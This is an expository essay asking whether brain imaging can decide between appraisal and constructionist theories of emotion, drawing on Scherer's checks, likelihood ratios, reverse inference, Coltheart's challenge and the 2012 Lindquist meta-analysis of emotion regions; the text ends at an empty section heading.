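# Can brain imaging decide between appraisal and constructionist theories of emotion?

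## The two families of theory and what brain imaging measures

An emotion such as anger or fear involves several changes at once. The heart speeds up or slows down, the face moves, an urge to act arises, and the person usually has a feeling that they can often name. Psychologists mostly agree on these changes but disagree about what causes them and what makes one set of them anger and another fear. Appraisal theorists hold that a person evaluates an event on several criteria, such as whether it is new, whether it matters to them and whether they can do anything about it, and that the results shape the rest of the response. Psychological constructionists hold that general mental operations, chiefly sensing one's own body and using stored knowledge, combine into an emotion much as they combine into a memory or a perception. On this view, the mind has no mechanisms reserved for emotion. Since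 affective neuroscience took shape as a field in the 1990s, researchers on both sides have looked to brain recordings for support.

Both families of theory have to explain why the same event affects people so differently. Scherer and Moors (2018), in *The Emotion Process*, cite an unpublished survey in which more than 3,000 working adults imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. About 43 per cent expected to feel anger, 38 per cent sadness, 24 per cent contempt and 14 per cent good humour, and many chose more than one. Respondents were guessing how they would feel and choosing from a fixed list, so the variation in their answers matters more than the exact percentages.

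### Appraisal theory and Scherer's checks

The psychologist Magda Arnold introduced the term "appraisal" to emotion research in 1960. William James had written in the 1880s as if merely seeing a bear could trigger the bodily changes that a person then feels as fear. According to Brosch (2013) in *Comment*, Arnold objected that the person must first register, however crudely, that the bear matters. She called this a "direct, immediate sense judgment of weal or woe", so from the start she did not mean deliberate thought.

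Many psychologists use the word "appraisal" loosely, but Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, reserve the name "appraisal theory" for accounts in which appraisal both triggers an emotional episode and determines which emotion it is. Most such theorists agree on a core set of variables: whether the event bears on one's goals, whether it helps or hinders them, how certain it is, who or what caused it, and whether one can cope. They disagree about others, such as novelty and fit with social norms. Two variables with two values each can distinguish four emotions, while seven continuous variables allow an unlimited number. People can respond to the same event with different emotions because they appraise it differently, but the same pattern of appraisal should generally lead to the same emotion.

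The most detailed theory of this kind is the component process model, which the Geneva psychologist Klaus Scherer has developed since the early 1980s. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* (Coutinho, Gentsch and colleagues, 2018) describes it as four checks in a fixed sequence, each containing narrower criteria.

| Check | Question | Criteria |
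|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does this event matter to me? | novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, relevance to goals |
| Implications | What follows from it? | cause, likelihood of outcomes, mismatch with expectation, help or hindrance to goals, urgency |
| Coping potential | Can I deal with it or adjust to it? | control, power, adjustment |
| Normative significance | How does it sit with my standards and those of others? | self-concept, internalized norms and values |

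The order concerns when results become available. Moors and colleagues note that in Scherer's model several checks can run in parallel, while their preliminary results arrive one after another. Each result then affects the body, the face and the readiness to act before the later ones arrive. (Richard Lazarus, another founder of the approach, thought instead that the results first combine into a pattern, which determines the emotion and through it the response.) The cycle repeats as the situation develops. For Scherer, feeling is a central representation of all these changes. It is often but not always conscious, and the person may or may not then label it.

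Critics have long objected that so many checks would be too slow to explain a sudden fright and too complex for an infant or an animal. In an interview with Scarantino (2015), *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences*, Scherer replied that the same checks can run at four levels. At the lowest level, largely innate circuits match a stimulus to a template, such as the shape of a snake. The second level uses learned schemas that work automatically, the third uses associations across the cortex, and the highest uses explicit reasoning with concepts. Scherer estimates that the first pass through the checks for novelty, pleasantness, goals and power takes 600 to 800 milliseconds.

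Appraisal theorists disagree about what an appraisal does. In a causal theory, the evaluation produces the emotional response. In a constitutive theory, appraisals describe what the emotion consists of. Being angry is, in part, experiencing somebody as blameworthy, which does not imply that a separate evaluation came first. Brosch cites the model of Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins as a non-causal theory, and says that the great majority of appraisal theorists hold causal theories. Scherer's model can look like both, because he counts appraisal as part of the emotional episode and also as the cause of its other parts. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2018), in *An Appraisal-Driven Componential Approach to the Emotional Brain*, compare this to memory, where psychologists treat the encoding of an experience as part of memory although it comes before any remembering. The difference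 between causal and constitutive theories matters for brain research because only a causal theorist needs to find an evaluation that precedes the bodily change.

### Construction from core affect and concepts

Lisa Feldman Barrett, Kristen Lindquist and their collaborators developed the constructionist model that figures most in the imaging debate. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues described this model in *The brain basis of emotion* (2012). They called it the "conceptual act model" and proposed four operations as a first approximation.

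Core affect is the mental representation of bodily changes. A person sometimes feels it as pleasure or displeasure with some degree of arousal. It tracks whether things nearby are good or bad for the organism. Core affect alone isn't an emotion, and Lindquist and colleagues assume that it has no psychological meaning until the person connects it with an object or event.

A person makes that connection through conceptualization, using stored experience to give present sensations a meaning that fits the situation. This happens automatically and without effort, and the result may or may not be an emotion. The same pounding heart can become an instance of fear, a physical symptom, or just a sense of being wound up. It can also become a quality of the thing in front of you, so that you find a man nasty without noticing any feeling of your own. Lindquist and colleagues therefore reject the common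 summary that their view reduces emotion to feeling good or bad.

Lindquist and colleagues hold that instances of anger share no physical regularity strong enough for people to learn the category from it, so people need the word "anger" to group them, just as infants use a shared name to group toys that look nothing alike. The last operation, executive attention, strengthens some representations and suppresses others, and so helps determine which of several possible interpretations prevails. It can do this without deliberate effort.

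In the model, these operations run at the same time and continuously constrain one another until a single coherent experience results.

### A stranger shouts at you

Suppose you are walking home and a man across the street shouts at you. In Scherer's model, you first detect the sudden noise. Scherer predicts that a new and relevant event briefly slows the heart, widens the pupils, raises the brows and eyelids, and interrupts whatever you were saying or doing. A harsh voice is also unpleasant in itself, which has different effects: the heart speeds up, the mouth dries, the brow lowers and you draw back. The man is looking at you, so the event concerns you. He seems furious and is crossing the road, which makes the event urgent and an obstacle to getting home safely.

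Up to this point your response could still become fear or anger, and the coping check determines which. If he is large and the street is empty, you judge your power low, want to get away, and become afraid. If you feel stronger than he is, the same obstruction leads to anger and an urge to shout back. Scherer makes the same distinction with James's bear, which frightens a hiker but angers somebody who feels a match for it and sees it going for the food. The check against norms comes last. You may notice that strangers have no business shouting at people, or realize that you have just walked in front of his bicycle and feel ashamed. Then you make out his words and learn that you have dropped your wallet. The checks run again with new results and your body responds to them, all without your needing the word "fear".

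The constructionist version starts before the shout. You slept badly, you have had two coffees, and the street runs uphill, so your core affect is already unpleasant and aroused. Your brain is predicting what the sights, sounds and bodily sensations of the walk mean. The shout violates that prediction, your bodily state shifts, and your brain reactivates earlier occasions: an angry teacher, a mugging that a friend described, a drunk who turned out to be harmless. These have very little in common physically, but the words "fear" and "anger" help to group them into categories. Executive attention favours some and suppresses others. If the ones that prevail belong to the category of fear, you experience an instance of fear. With a different history or on a different street, you could have experienced the same racing heart as anger or the after-effects of the coffee, or simply perceived the man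 as horrible.

In Barrett and Lindquist's version of this second account, interpretation is under way before the shout and can influence the bodily state that it interprets. Older constructionists held, roughly, that bodily arousal came first and interpretation followed.

### Where the two accounts agree and where they can differ

Neither family of theories requires a brain region dedicated to anger. Brosch, an appraisal theorist, grants that both treat emotions as made of more basic parts, that these parts need not be specific to emotion, and that context matters a great deal. He also suggests that an early appraisal followed by a more elaborate one resembles what constructionists call core affect followed by conceptualization.

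He thinks the main difference is in what starts the response. Appraisal theorists hold that your heart races because you have already evaluated the shout as relevant, so the racing heart carries information about the event. For constructionists, the bodily change may have many causes, some unrelated to the shout, and categorization gives it meaning. Appraisal theorists have challenged this view by asking what changes core affect in the first place. Constructionists reply that a few stimuli, such as loud noises, act on the nervous system directly, and that most others acquire their effect through learned association. This reply narrows the gap more than either side tends to admit, because Moors and colleagues count the activation of a learned association as one of the mechanisms of appraisal. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what should be called appraisal.

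The two families differ more clearly on order, though the contrast is mainly with Scherer. He expects appraisal results to come in a fixed sequence, while Barrett and Lindquist expect mutual influence throughout. Other appraisal theorists find his sequence too restrictive, so a failure to find it would count against his model but not theirs.

The third difference concerns emotion concepts. Scherer and Moors treat categorizing and labelling an emotion as "secondary, optional steps", whereas Lindquist and colleagues call emotion words essential to their model. Scherer denies that you need the concept of fear to be afraid, but his highest level of appraisal uses many other concepts. For example, you need the concept of a mugger to appraise somebody as one.

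Both sides also link the components of their theories to brain regions or networks. Lindquist and colleagues assign core affect to a set of regions that includes the amygdala (a small structure deep in each temporal lobe), the insula, the orbitofrontal cortex and parts of the brainstem. They assign conceptualization to the default network, which is also active when people remember the past or imagine the future. Sander and colleagues propose five networks, one each for elicitation, expression, bodily reaction, action tendency and feeling, but concede that the precise mechanisms remain unknown. Appraisal theorists themselves have not settled whether individual appraisal variables have their own neural mechanisms. Lindquist and colleagues portray many appraisal models as sets of dedicated mechanisms, such as one for novelty and another for blocked goals. Brosch replies that an appraisal may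 use regions that also support ordinary cognition, and that it becomes emotional when the information it processes is relevant to a person's concerns.

### Basic emotion theory, the third party

In much of the imaging debate, the main target was a view outside both families, basic emotion theory. It holds that a small number of emotions (usually anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness) are inherited biological states that do not break down into simpler psychological parts. Paul Ekman describes each as a family of states with a characteristic expression, physiology and set of triggers. Jaak Panksepp looked for circuits that humans share with other mammals. Many researchers in this tradition adopted a locationist view, which assigns each emotion its own brain region or anatomical network. The most popular version places fear in the amygdala, disgust in the insula, anger in the orbitofrontal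 cortex and sadness in the anterior cingulate cortex. Some versions of basic emotion theory do without such locations and instead tie each emotion to an inherited programme with its own pattern of bodily arousal.

Lindquist and colleagues compared the locationist view with their own in a meta-analysis that found no brain region specific to a single emotion. They left out appraisal theories, arguing that few appraisal researchers had yet studied the brain. But they said that some of these theories share the assumptions of basic emotion theory, because they hold that a particular set of appraisals triggers a particular discrete emotion. Brosch thinks this is true of Ira Roseman's model but not of most other appraisal theories. Scherer, for example, uses the term "modal" emotions for the common patterns of appraisal that languages name. These patterns recur because everyone experiences losses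 and blocked goals, but a great many others also occur.

### What the recording methods pick up

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, more oxygen-rich blood flows to it over the next few seconds, which changes the magnetic signal that the scanner detects. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically two or three millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. It records from the whole brain at once, including deep structures such as the amygdala, but it tracks timing poorly. The signal peaks about five seconds after a brief event, so Scherer's first pass, which takes less than a second, usually blurs into a single rise and fall. fMRI also cannot readily separate two groups of neurons that do different jobs inside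 one voxel. Because the raw signal has no meaningful zero, researchers nearly always report a difference between two conditions, such as angry and neutral faces, and the choice of comparison affects the result.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, which arise when large numbers of neurons, mostly in the cortex, are active in synchrony. It follows changes within milliseconds. Coutinho and colleagues analysed recordings from 64 electrodes, each sampled 512 times a second. Blinks, muscle tension and unrelated brain activity make a single trial very noisy, so researchers present the same kind of event many times and average the responses. The result is an event-related potential, a wave of peaks and troughs time-locked to the event. This repetition is a problem for emotion research, because recording can take hours, and by the fiftieth unpleasant picture a participant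 may be bored or tired and no longer appraising it as new. EEG is also poor at locating activity, because the skull smears the signal, many different arrangements of sources inside the head could produce the same voltages on the scalp, and deep structures contribute little to them.

Electrodes inside the brain avoid most of this compromise. Surgeons implant them in some patients with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures begin, and some of these patients agree to take part in experiments. The electrodes record the combined activity of neurons within a few millimetres, and very fine wires can isolate single cells. Both have millisecond timing and can record from places as deep as the amygdala. Researchers can therefore test whether one region responds before another. fMRI is too slow to show this, and EEG can seldom trace a signal to a deep structure. But the groups are small, the patients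 take medication, and their illness may have altered the tissue being recorded. Surgeons also choose the electrode sites on clinical grounds alone, so most of each patient's brain goes unrecorded, and the recorded part differs between patients.

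## How a brain result could favour one theory over the other

Put an angry person in a scanner, and an appraisal theorist and a constructionist will both find something in the images that their theory led them to expect. Neither has gained anything yet. A result favours theory A over theory B only so far as A made that result more probable than B did. The likelihood ratio measures this, with the upright bar standing for "given":

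likelihood ratio = P(result | A) ÷ P(result | B)

To get the new odds of A against B, you multiply your prior odds by the ratio. If you thought the two theories equally probable and the ratio is 3, you should now think A three times as probable as B. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however well both theories fit the result.

### An example with invented numbers

The finding that no brain region is specific to a single emotion might have a probability of 0.9 if a constructionist theory is true, 0.85 if an appraisal theory is true and 0.1 if the locationist view is true. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to put the first two close together, because appraisal theorists do not expect a brain region specific to anger either. The finding would then favour construction over appraisal by a ratio of 0.9 to 0.85, or about 1.06. Someone who started with even odds between the two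 would move to probabilities of about 0.51 for construction and 0.49 for appraisal. Moving the odds to ten to one would take about forty independent results of the same strength.

The same finding favours construction over the locationist view by nine to one, and appraisal theory over the locationist view by eight and a half to one. It is therefore strong evidence against the locationist view but does little to decide between construction and appraisal theory. The probability of 0.1 given to the finding on the locationist view also depends on which version of that view is meant. Scarantino, for instance, has argued that an emotion could have a specialized network even if each region in it also does other work, and on that version the finding is much less surprising.

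This arithmetic relies on a comparative rule called the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking stated in 1965. Some philosophers want to measure evidence by likelihoods alone, and *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) defends this position against the charge that it cannot guide belief. The position is attractive here because appraisal theorists and constructionists are unlikely to agree on the starting odds. But Deborah Mayo objects in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) that anyone who hunts for a good fit, or keeps trying, can easily find a rival hypothesis that makes the data more likely.

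Her objection matters for theories as flexible as these. Under any theory, the probabilities of a result and of its absence must add up to one. If constructionists could have explained the discovery of an anger region as easily as its absence, the probability of its absence under their theory should have been about 0.5, not 0.9. Researchers should set these probabilities before the experiment, based on what the theorists have already committed themselves to.

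### Reverse inference

Many arguments from brain images to mental processes rely on reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a region that earlier studies found active during some process, and concludes that the process has occurred again. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of this reasoning. It would be deductively valid only if nothing else ever activated the region.

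It can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' theorem to work out how much:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) ÷ P(activity)

The bottom term covers every way the region can become active, with or without the process. The more processes a region is involved in, the larger this term gets, and the weaker the evidence its activity provides for any one of them.

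Poldrack tried this on Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks connect with language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide. He found it in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 per cent) and 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8 per cent), a ratio of about 2.3. Someone who initially put the chance that a task involved language at 50 per cent should raise it to 69 per cent after seeing the activity. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

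A starting probability of 50 per cent is also usually too high, because researchers mostly resort to reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process. If the starting probability is 10 per cent, the same activity raises it only to 20. Smaller regions give stronger evidence, with a ratio of 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre one, but the regions that researchers name tend to be large. Poldrack warned that his categories were crude. The problem is worse for emotion research, because nobody can estimate how selectively a region responds to blocked goals from a database that files studies under headings such as "language" and "reasoning".

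Appraisal and constructionist theories can both explain activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brosch suggests that this region may appraise whether an event helps or hinders a goal, because it also detects conflicts in ordinary tasks. He cites studies in which its activity predicted rises in bodily arousal and negative feeling, and takes them as a sign that it links the detection of a blocked goal to the emotional response. A constructionist can read the same activity as a change in core affect, which by definition represents the body. Locationists have placed sadness there. All three groups infer a mental process from activity in a region with many functions, and the activity is roughly what each group would expect.

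Reverse inference works better when it is used to choose between two specific accounts of what a task involves. You then need only the probability that the region is active under each account, not a full list of what activates it. If language activates the cube 19 per cent of the time and the one serious alternative activates it 2 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the ratio is above 9, even though dozens of irrelevant processes also activate the cube. This shows only that one account is better than the other, and both may be wrong. Philosophers call this danger choosing the "best of a bad lot", as Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022) note in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. They also distinguish strong reverse inference, which gives grounds for accepting a hypothesis, from weak reverse inference, which only identifies a hypothesis worth testing. Brosch's suggestion about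 the cingulate is acceptable as weak reverse inference.

### Coltheart's challenge

The psychologist Max Coltheart went further than Poldrack. In 2006 he claimed that no imaging study to date had produced data that could distinguish between competing psychological theories, and he invited colleagues to prove him wrong. *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships* (Roskies, 2009) sets out his terms. Colleagues had to state two theories in purely psychological language, show that one predicted some pattern of imaging data and the other predicted its absence, and then point to a study that found which prediction was right. The data needed only to favour one theory, not to prove it.

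Colleagues sent Coltheart examples, and he rejected them. Carlo Umiltà, for instance, asked whether deliberate attention and attention captured by a sudden event are controlled by one cognitive system or two. Umiltà argued that imaging had found separate brain networks and so favoured two systems. Coltheart answered that "brain system" could replace "cognitive system" throughout Umiltà's paper without changing anything, so the theories had been about the brain all along. He had earlier compared the mind to software and said that no amount of knowledge about the hardware would tell you anything serious about it. *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* (2006) makes a milder version of the complaint, arguing that cognitive theories often make no necessary prediction about what imaging measures, so imaging is a poor basis for choosing between them.

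Roskies replies that Coltheart had set an impossible task. A theory that mentions only inputs, mental functions and outputs cannot by itself entail anything about places in the brain. It needs a further assumption linking functions to places, for example that activity in the same structures is evidence of the same functions and activity in different structures is evidence of different ones. Coltheart had said he accepted some systematic mapping from function to structure, and given such a mapping, Umiltà's result provides at least some reason to prefer two systems. The neuroscientist Richard Henson, who took part in the same exchange, worried more about the mapping assumption than about any disputed example, because without it imaging could not bear on psychological theories at all.

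By 2013 Coltheart had softened his position. In *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* he allows that imaging might inform a theory if somebody adds explicit and plausible proposals about how cognition relates to the brain. He also warns against the "consistency fallacy", in which researchers count a result in favour of a theory merely because it is consistent with the theory, without showing that the experiment could have contradicted the theory. If neither theory implies anything about an outcome, the outcome's probability has to come from general knowledge of the brain. That probability is the same under both theories, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result favours neither.

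The fallacy is common. Coltheart and three colleagues surveyed fMRI studies of cognition published in eight journals between 2007 and 2011. Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher (2013) report in *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* that 89 per cent of the studies aimed to locate a process and 11 per cent to test a theory. About half of the theory-testing studies committed the fallacy, so only about one study in twenty tested a theory without committing it. But they also point out that behavioural experiments have not done obviously better. A review of 13 prominent controversies in cognitive and social psychology found only one that researchers had clearly resolved, and they had used brain imaging to resolve it.

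Mather and colleagues argue that a scan can test a theory that doesn't mention the brain. In their best example, psychologists disagreed about whether attention selects places, features or whole objects. Participants watched a face superimposed transparently on a house, with one of the two moving. The face and the house were in the same place, so selection by place should have favoured neither, and selection by feature should have enhanced only the motion. When participants attended to the motion of the house, activity also rose in a region that responds selectively to houses and scenes, as it should if attention selects whole objects. The region was useful because earlier work had established what it responds to, and its location didn't matter. Emotion researchers have no equally trusted marker for perceived control or core affect, which is much of the reason they can't simply copy the design.

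Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, grant that imaging seldom confirms or refines a psychological generalization, but they think it helps researchers choose between mechanisms that could explain one. For example, most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Their reluctance to push could come from a moral rule against using people or from a negative emotion. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they judged such cases. Dilemmas like the bridge produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala, which Del Pinal and Nathan link with negative emotion, and no extra activity in areas that they link with applying rules. Del Pinal and Nathan conclude that the emotional mechanism is more likely. They also cite a behavioural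 finding that people were more willing to push after experimenters had put them in a good mood.

### The linking assumption

The conclusion about the trolley depends on what Del Pinal and Nathan call bridge laws, statements that tie a mental process to a pattern of brain activity. A constructionist might not accept the one used here. Lindquist and colleagues assign conceptualization to the default network, which includes the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, so the same scan could mean that the footbridge case calls up more remembered and imagined experience than the switch case does. A different bridge law would therefore change the conclusion drawn from the scan, even though the psychological hypotheses stayed the same.

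Strictly, each probability in the ratio is the probability of the result given both the theory and the link, so doubt about the link weakens the evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the link holds, a result has a probability of 0.9 under one theory and 0.3 under the other, and if it doesn't hold, 0.6 under both. If you are sure the link holds, the ratio is 3. If you think it is as likely to fail as to hold, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.45, and the ratio drops to about 1.7.

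Constructionists have a principled reason to distrust links between mental processes and single regions. Lindquist and colleagues assume that what a region does depends partly on the network it is firing with, so the amygdala or the insula need not do the same thing on two occasions. A fair test should use a link that both sides can accept, perhaps timing or the similarity between patterns of activity. Henson (2006) recommends testing whether conditions produce qualitatively different patterns, which can count against a theory on which they engage the same processes. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* supports the same approach. It used experts' judgements of which mental processes each task involves to predict activity during tasks its models had not been trained on. Psychological theories rarely imply where activity will occur, but they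 nearly always imply which tasks share processes, and therefore which brain maps should look alike.

### Five predictions

The difference between causal appraisal theories and Barrett and Lindquist's model implies that each of five possible results should be more likely under one than under the other. For each result, however, some theorists could explain it without giving up their theory.

The first thing to test is the order of events, because a cause must precede its effect. If your heart races because you registered the shout as relevant, some neural sign of relevance must come before the signal to the heart. Scherer's theory also predicts a fixed sequence of checks, which Barrett and Lindquist have no reason to expect. But finding that simple checks come before complex ones would favour him only slightly, because detecting a sudden noise takes less computation than detecting a breach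 of manners, so a constructionist can expect that order too. A more decisive test would tell participants before each event whether they will be able to stop it, so that they already have the information Scherer expects the brain to process late. He should still expect relevance to affect the response before control does, whereas a constructionist should expect the knowledge of control to affect it from the start.

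Other appraisal theorists require only that some appraisal come before the response. Constructionists can explain an early sign of relevance as a prediction or a learned association. Brosch also allows feedback from the body to enter the appraisal as it continues, so after the first fraction of a second no theory implies a clear order of appraisal and response.

An experiment could test whether appraisal has an effect of its own by changing appraisal while keeping emotion concepts fixed. Participants might hear the same unpleasant blasts of noise in two conditions, but believe in only one of them that a button will cut the noise short. On a causal appraisal theory, this belief should alter heart rate, the urge to act and the associated brain activity, even in people who would give their state the same name in both conditions. A constructionist would not expect the response to change if the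 conceptualization did not, and would prefer the opposite experiment, which keeps the noise and the button the same and prompts people with the word "fear" or "anger".

People who think they can stop a noise also understand their situation differently, and Lindquist and colleagues can count that understanding as part of conceptualization. The experiment therefore can't count against constructionists who use the term so broadly, only against those who give emotion categories the decisive role. If the belief changes nothing, appraisal theorists can reply that the instruction may have reached deliberate reasoning without reaching the innate or learned level at which Scherer places the fast checks.

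Scherer and Moors treat labelling as optional, so they should expect someone who has completely lost the concepts of fear and anger to still respond differently to threats that the person can and can't master, with matching differences in brain activity. Lindquist and colleagues call emotion words essential to their model, so they should expect that person's states to merge into something like pleasant or unpleasant, calm or worked up.

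If a disease destroys a patient's concepts, the survival of distinct emotions would be stronger evidence than their loss. Such a disease will often damage the ability to evaluate events as well, so appraisal theorists would not be very surprised by the loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the emotions survive with a probability of 0.5 on an appraisal theory and 0.2 on the constructionist one. Survival then favours appraisal by 2.5 to 1, while loss (0.5 against 0.8) favours construction by only 1.6 to 1. Appraisal theorists can also accept the loss of guilt or envy, which may need concepts at Scherer's highest level of processing. If the emotions survive, a constructionist can reply that a patient who has lost the word "anger" may keep much of the concept, or that words matter only while a child is learning the categories. Either reply is consistent with the theory but gives up the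 claim that made the prediction interesting.

Researchers could also test whether the brain represents an appraisal in the same way across situations. They would train a decoder, a program that predicts a mental state from a pattern of brain activity, to distinguish card-game losses caused by the participant from those caused by another person. They would then test it on social embarrassments. If appraisals are repeatable mechanisms, the decoder should do better than chance. If the brain assembles each instance of emotion from experiences that suit the occasion, as constructionists hold, there is less reason to expect the same pattern in both situations. The self-caused and other-caused events must be equally unpleasant and arousing, or the decoder could succeed by detecting differences in core affect, which constructionists also expect to recur.

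If the two situations did not share a code for agency, that would not be strong evidence against an appraisal theory such as Scherer's, because Scherer thinks that the same check can run at several levels, and those levels may not use the same code. Finding a shared code would not decide between the theories either. People ask "Who did this?" about broken windows as well as insults, so a constructionist can call a general code for agency ordinary conceptual knowledge. To count against that view, the code would also have to predict the bodily response in both situations.

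Researchers can also compare the two theories' vocabularies directly. They collect ratings of many events on appraisal variables, on pleasantness and arousal, and on emotion categories, then build a model from each set to predict brain activity. They use variance partitioning to estimate the share of activity that only one set explains. A causal appraisal theorist should expect ratings of control or blame to explain activity that pleasantness, arousal and emotion categories do not. A constructionist who thinks that core affect and emotion categories carry most of the information should expect appraisal ratings to add little.

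Few constructionists are committed to anything that strong. They hold that instances of anger differ a great deal, so they would also expect detailed descriptions of a situation to explain more than the word "anger" does. The ratings are also judgements that people make with concepts, usually after the event. If an appraisal model did better, that would show that appraisal variables describe emotional events well, but not that they cause emotions.

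### Appraisals as descriptions

Constitutive appraisal theorists, who hold that blame is part of anger rather than its cause, could accept that conclusion. They expect brain activity during anger to carry information about blame, and they expect the anger to change when the blame does, but they don't predict which comes first.

Lindquist and colleagues accept appraisals in the same sense, as descriptions of the features of an emotional experience. They cite the non-causal theorists Clore and Ortony, and write that conceptualization can be said to produce appraisals. If a constitutive theorist and a constructionist make the same assumptions about how experience shows up in the brain, they will assign the same probability to nearly any scan. Collecting more such scans will not favour either theory, because the likelihood ratio stays at 1. The loss of emotion concepts may be an exception. A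 constitutive theorist can hold that a person without any concept of anger could still experience a man as blameworthy, and so be angry with him. A theorist who does hold this makes a prediction that Lindquist and colleagues reject.

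## The 2012 meta-analysis that found no brain region specific to one emotion

By the end of 2007, researchers had scanned people during anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness in dozens of small studies, with conflicting results about where in the brain each emotion occurs. Lindquist and colleagues combined 91 of these studies to find out whether any region was active in every instance of one emotion (consistent) and in no instance of another (specific). This kind of meta-analysis uses the published coordinates of each study's peaks of activity, rather than the raw scans, to find places where peaks from many studies cluster.

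According to the article's *Supplementary Materials*, the full database held 656 contrasts, or comparisons between two conditions, from 234 studies. The analysis kept the 240 contrasts that compared one of the five emotions with a neutral condition in healthy adults. It left out surprise, contempt and amusement because too few teams had studied them. It also left out contrasts of general pleasantness or arousal, to give the locationist view the clearest possible test.

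The studies' samples ranged from 6 to 66 people. Only three studies covered all five emotions, and in all three the participants looked at other people's emotional expressions. More than half of the studies were of this kind, which Lindquist and colleagues call emotion perception. They analysed it separately from emotion experience, which experimenters induced with pictures, films, odours or memories. Much of the evidence therefore bears only indirectly on how people come to have emotions, because someone who looks at a photograph of a scowling stranger may recognize anger without feeling any.

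### What each analysis could show

Studies differ in how many peaks they report. If every peak counted separately, a contrast with 15 peaks would have more than twice the influence of one with six. The method therefore treats the contrast as the unit of analysis and gives more weight to contrasts with large samples and with statistics that generalize beyond the people scanned.

In the density analysis, the researchers measured how often contrasts for one emotion had reported activity within 10 millimetres of each voxel in the brain. They compared this with the rate for the other four emotions together and checked whether the difference was larger than they would expect by chance anywhere in the brain. Because the result is relative to the background, extra activity in the amygdala would not count if studies of fear reported more activity everywhere.

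The chi-square analysis took the voxels that had passed the density analysis and compared the proportion of contrasts reporting activity there for one emotion with the proportion for all others, ignoring the rest of the brain. A region can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of fear contrasts and 40 per cent of all other contrasts report activity in the amygdala, but fear contrasts report much less activity elsewhere. The amygdala could then pass the density analysis for fear because it is active more often than the rest of the brain. But if you saw it active in a new scan, you would learn nothing about which emotion the person was feeling. Lindquist and colleagues called a region functionally selective for an emotion only if it passed both tests.

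The meta-analysis used logistic regressions to predict whether a contrast would report activity in a given region, based on the emotion, how the experimenters induced it, and features of the task. The aim was to separate the effect of an emotion from the effects of the methods researchers habitually use to study it. But the regressions were exploratory. They were also stepwise, meaning the software kept the predictors that fitted best, which tends to make those predictors look stronger than they are.

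### The amygdala, insula, orbitofrontal cortex and anterior cingulate

The four most popular locationist claims did badly. The table shows which emotions each analysis associated with each region.

| Region and locationist claim | Density | Chi-square | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala: fear | fear perception and disgust experience on both sides; sadness perception in one voxel on the left | disgust experience | left: fear perception, disgust experience; right: any highly arousing emotion |
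| Anterior insula: disgust | right: disgust perception; left: disgust, and anger experience in two voxels | right: disgust perception in a few voxels; left: anger experience in one voxel | right: attending to one's own feelings; left: anger experience |
| Lateral orbitofrontal cortex: anger | left: disgust experience; right: disgust perception | same as density | left: anger experience; right: disgust perception |
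| Anterior cingulate: sadness | fear perception, in the part towards the middle of the cingulate | no test possible for this type of cluster | demanding tasks |

The amygdala was consistently active when people perceived fear, but no more often, in absolute terms, than when they perceived other emotions. Its activity was not distinctive when people felt fear. It was selective only for the experience of disgust.

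Lindquist and colleagues explain this by proposing that the amygdala responds to things in the surroundings that are new, uncertain or otherwise important. Of the 57 contrasts on fear perception, 53 used startled faces, which people seldom see in daily life. Of the 43 contrasts on disgust experience, 15 used unusual and highly arousing images, such as maggots or mutilated bodies. The explanation is plausible but fits these numbers loosely, because unusual stimuli were much more common in the fear studies than in the disgust studies, yet the amygdala was selective only for disgust.

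One reason may be the comparison group. The researchers compared fear perception with the perception of other emotions, mostly in faces, and disgust experience with the experience of other emotions. Experimenters have often induced sadness by asking people to remember something sad, but have usually induced disgust with pictures or films. In the regressions, activity in the left amygdala was less likely when people recalled or imagined an event. The disgust result may therefore partly reflect the difference between looking at something and remembering it. The same difference may also partly explain why the analysis did not link the amygdala to fear experience.

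The locationist claim had somewhat more support in the insula. The right anterior insula was selective for disgust perception, though only in a handful of voxels. But it was also more likely to be active when participants evaluated their own feelings, and other studies have found it active during stomach distension, bodily movement and orgasm. Lindquist and colleagues think this suggests that the region represents bodily feelings in awareness. On their account, people who see the wrinkled nose and curled lip of disgust simulate the feeling in their own gut.

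Lindquist and colleagues accept only one result, from the orbitofrontal cortex, as partial support for a locationist claim. In their regressions, the left lateral part of this region was more likely to be active when people experienced anger than when they experienced any other emotion. The same was true of the left insula and several other areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes, which would be unexpected if anger were located in just one of them. The researchers suggest that these areas together may support the motivation to approach something, since angry people often want to move towards whatever has angered them. There was no comparable result for sadness and the cingulate.

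### How strong the evidence against locations is

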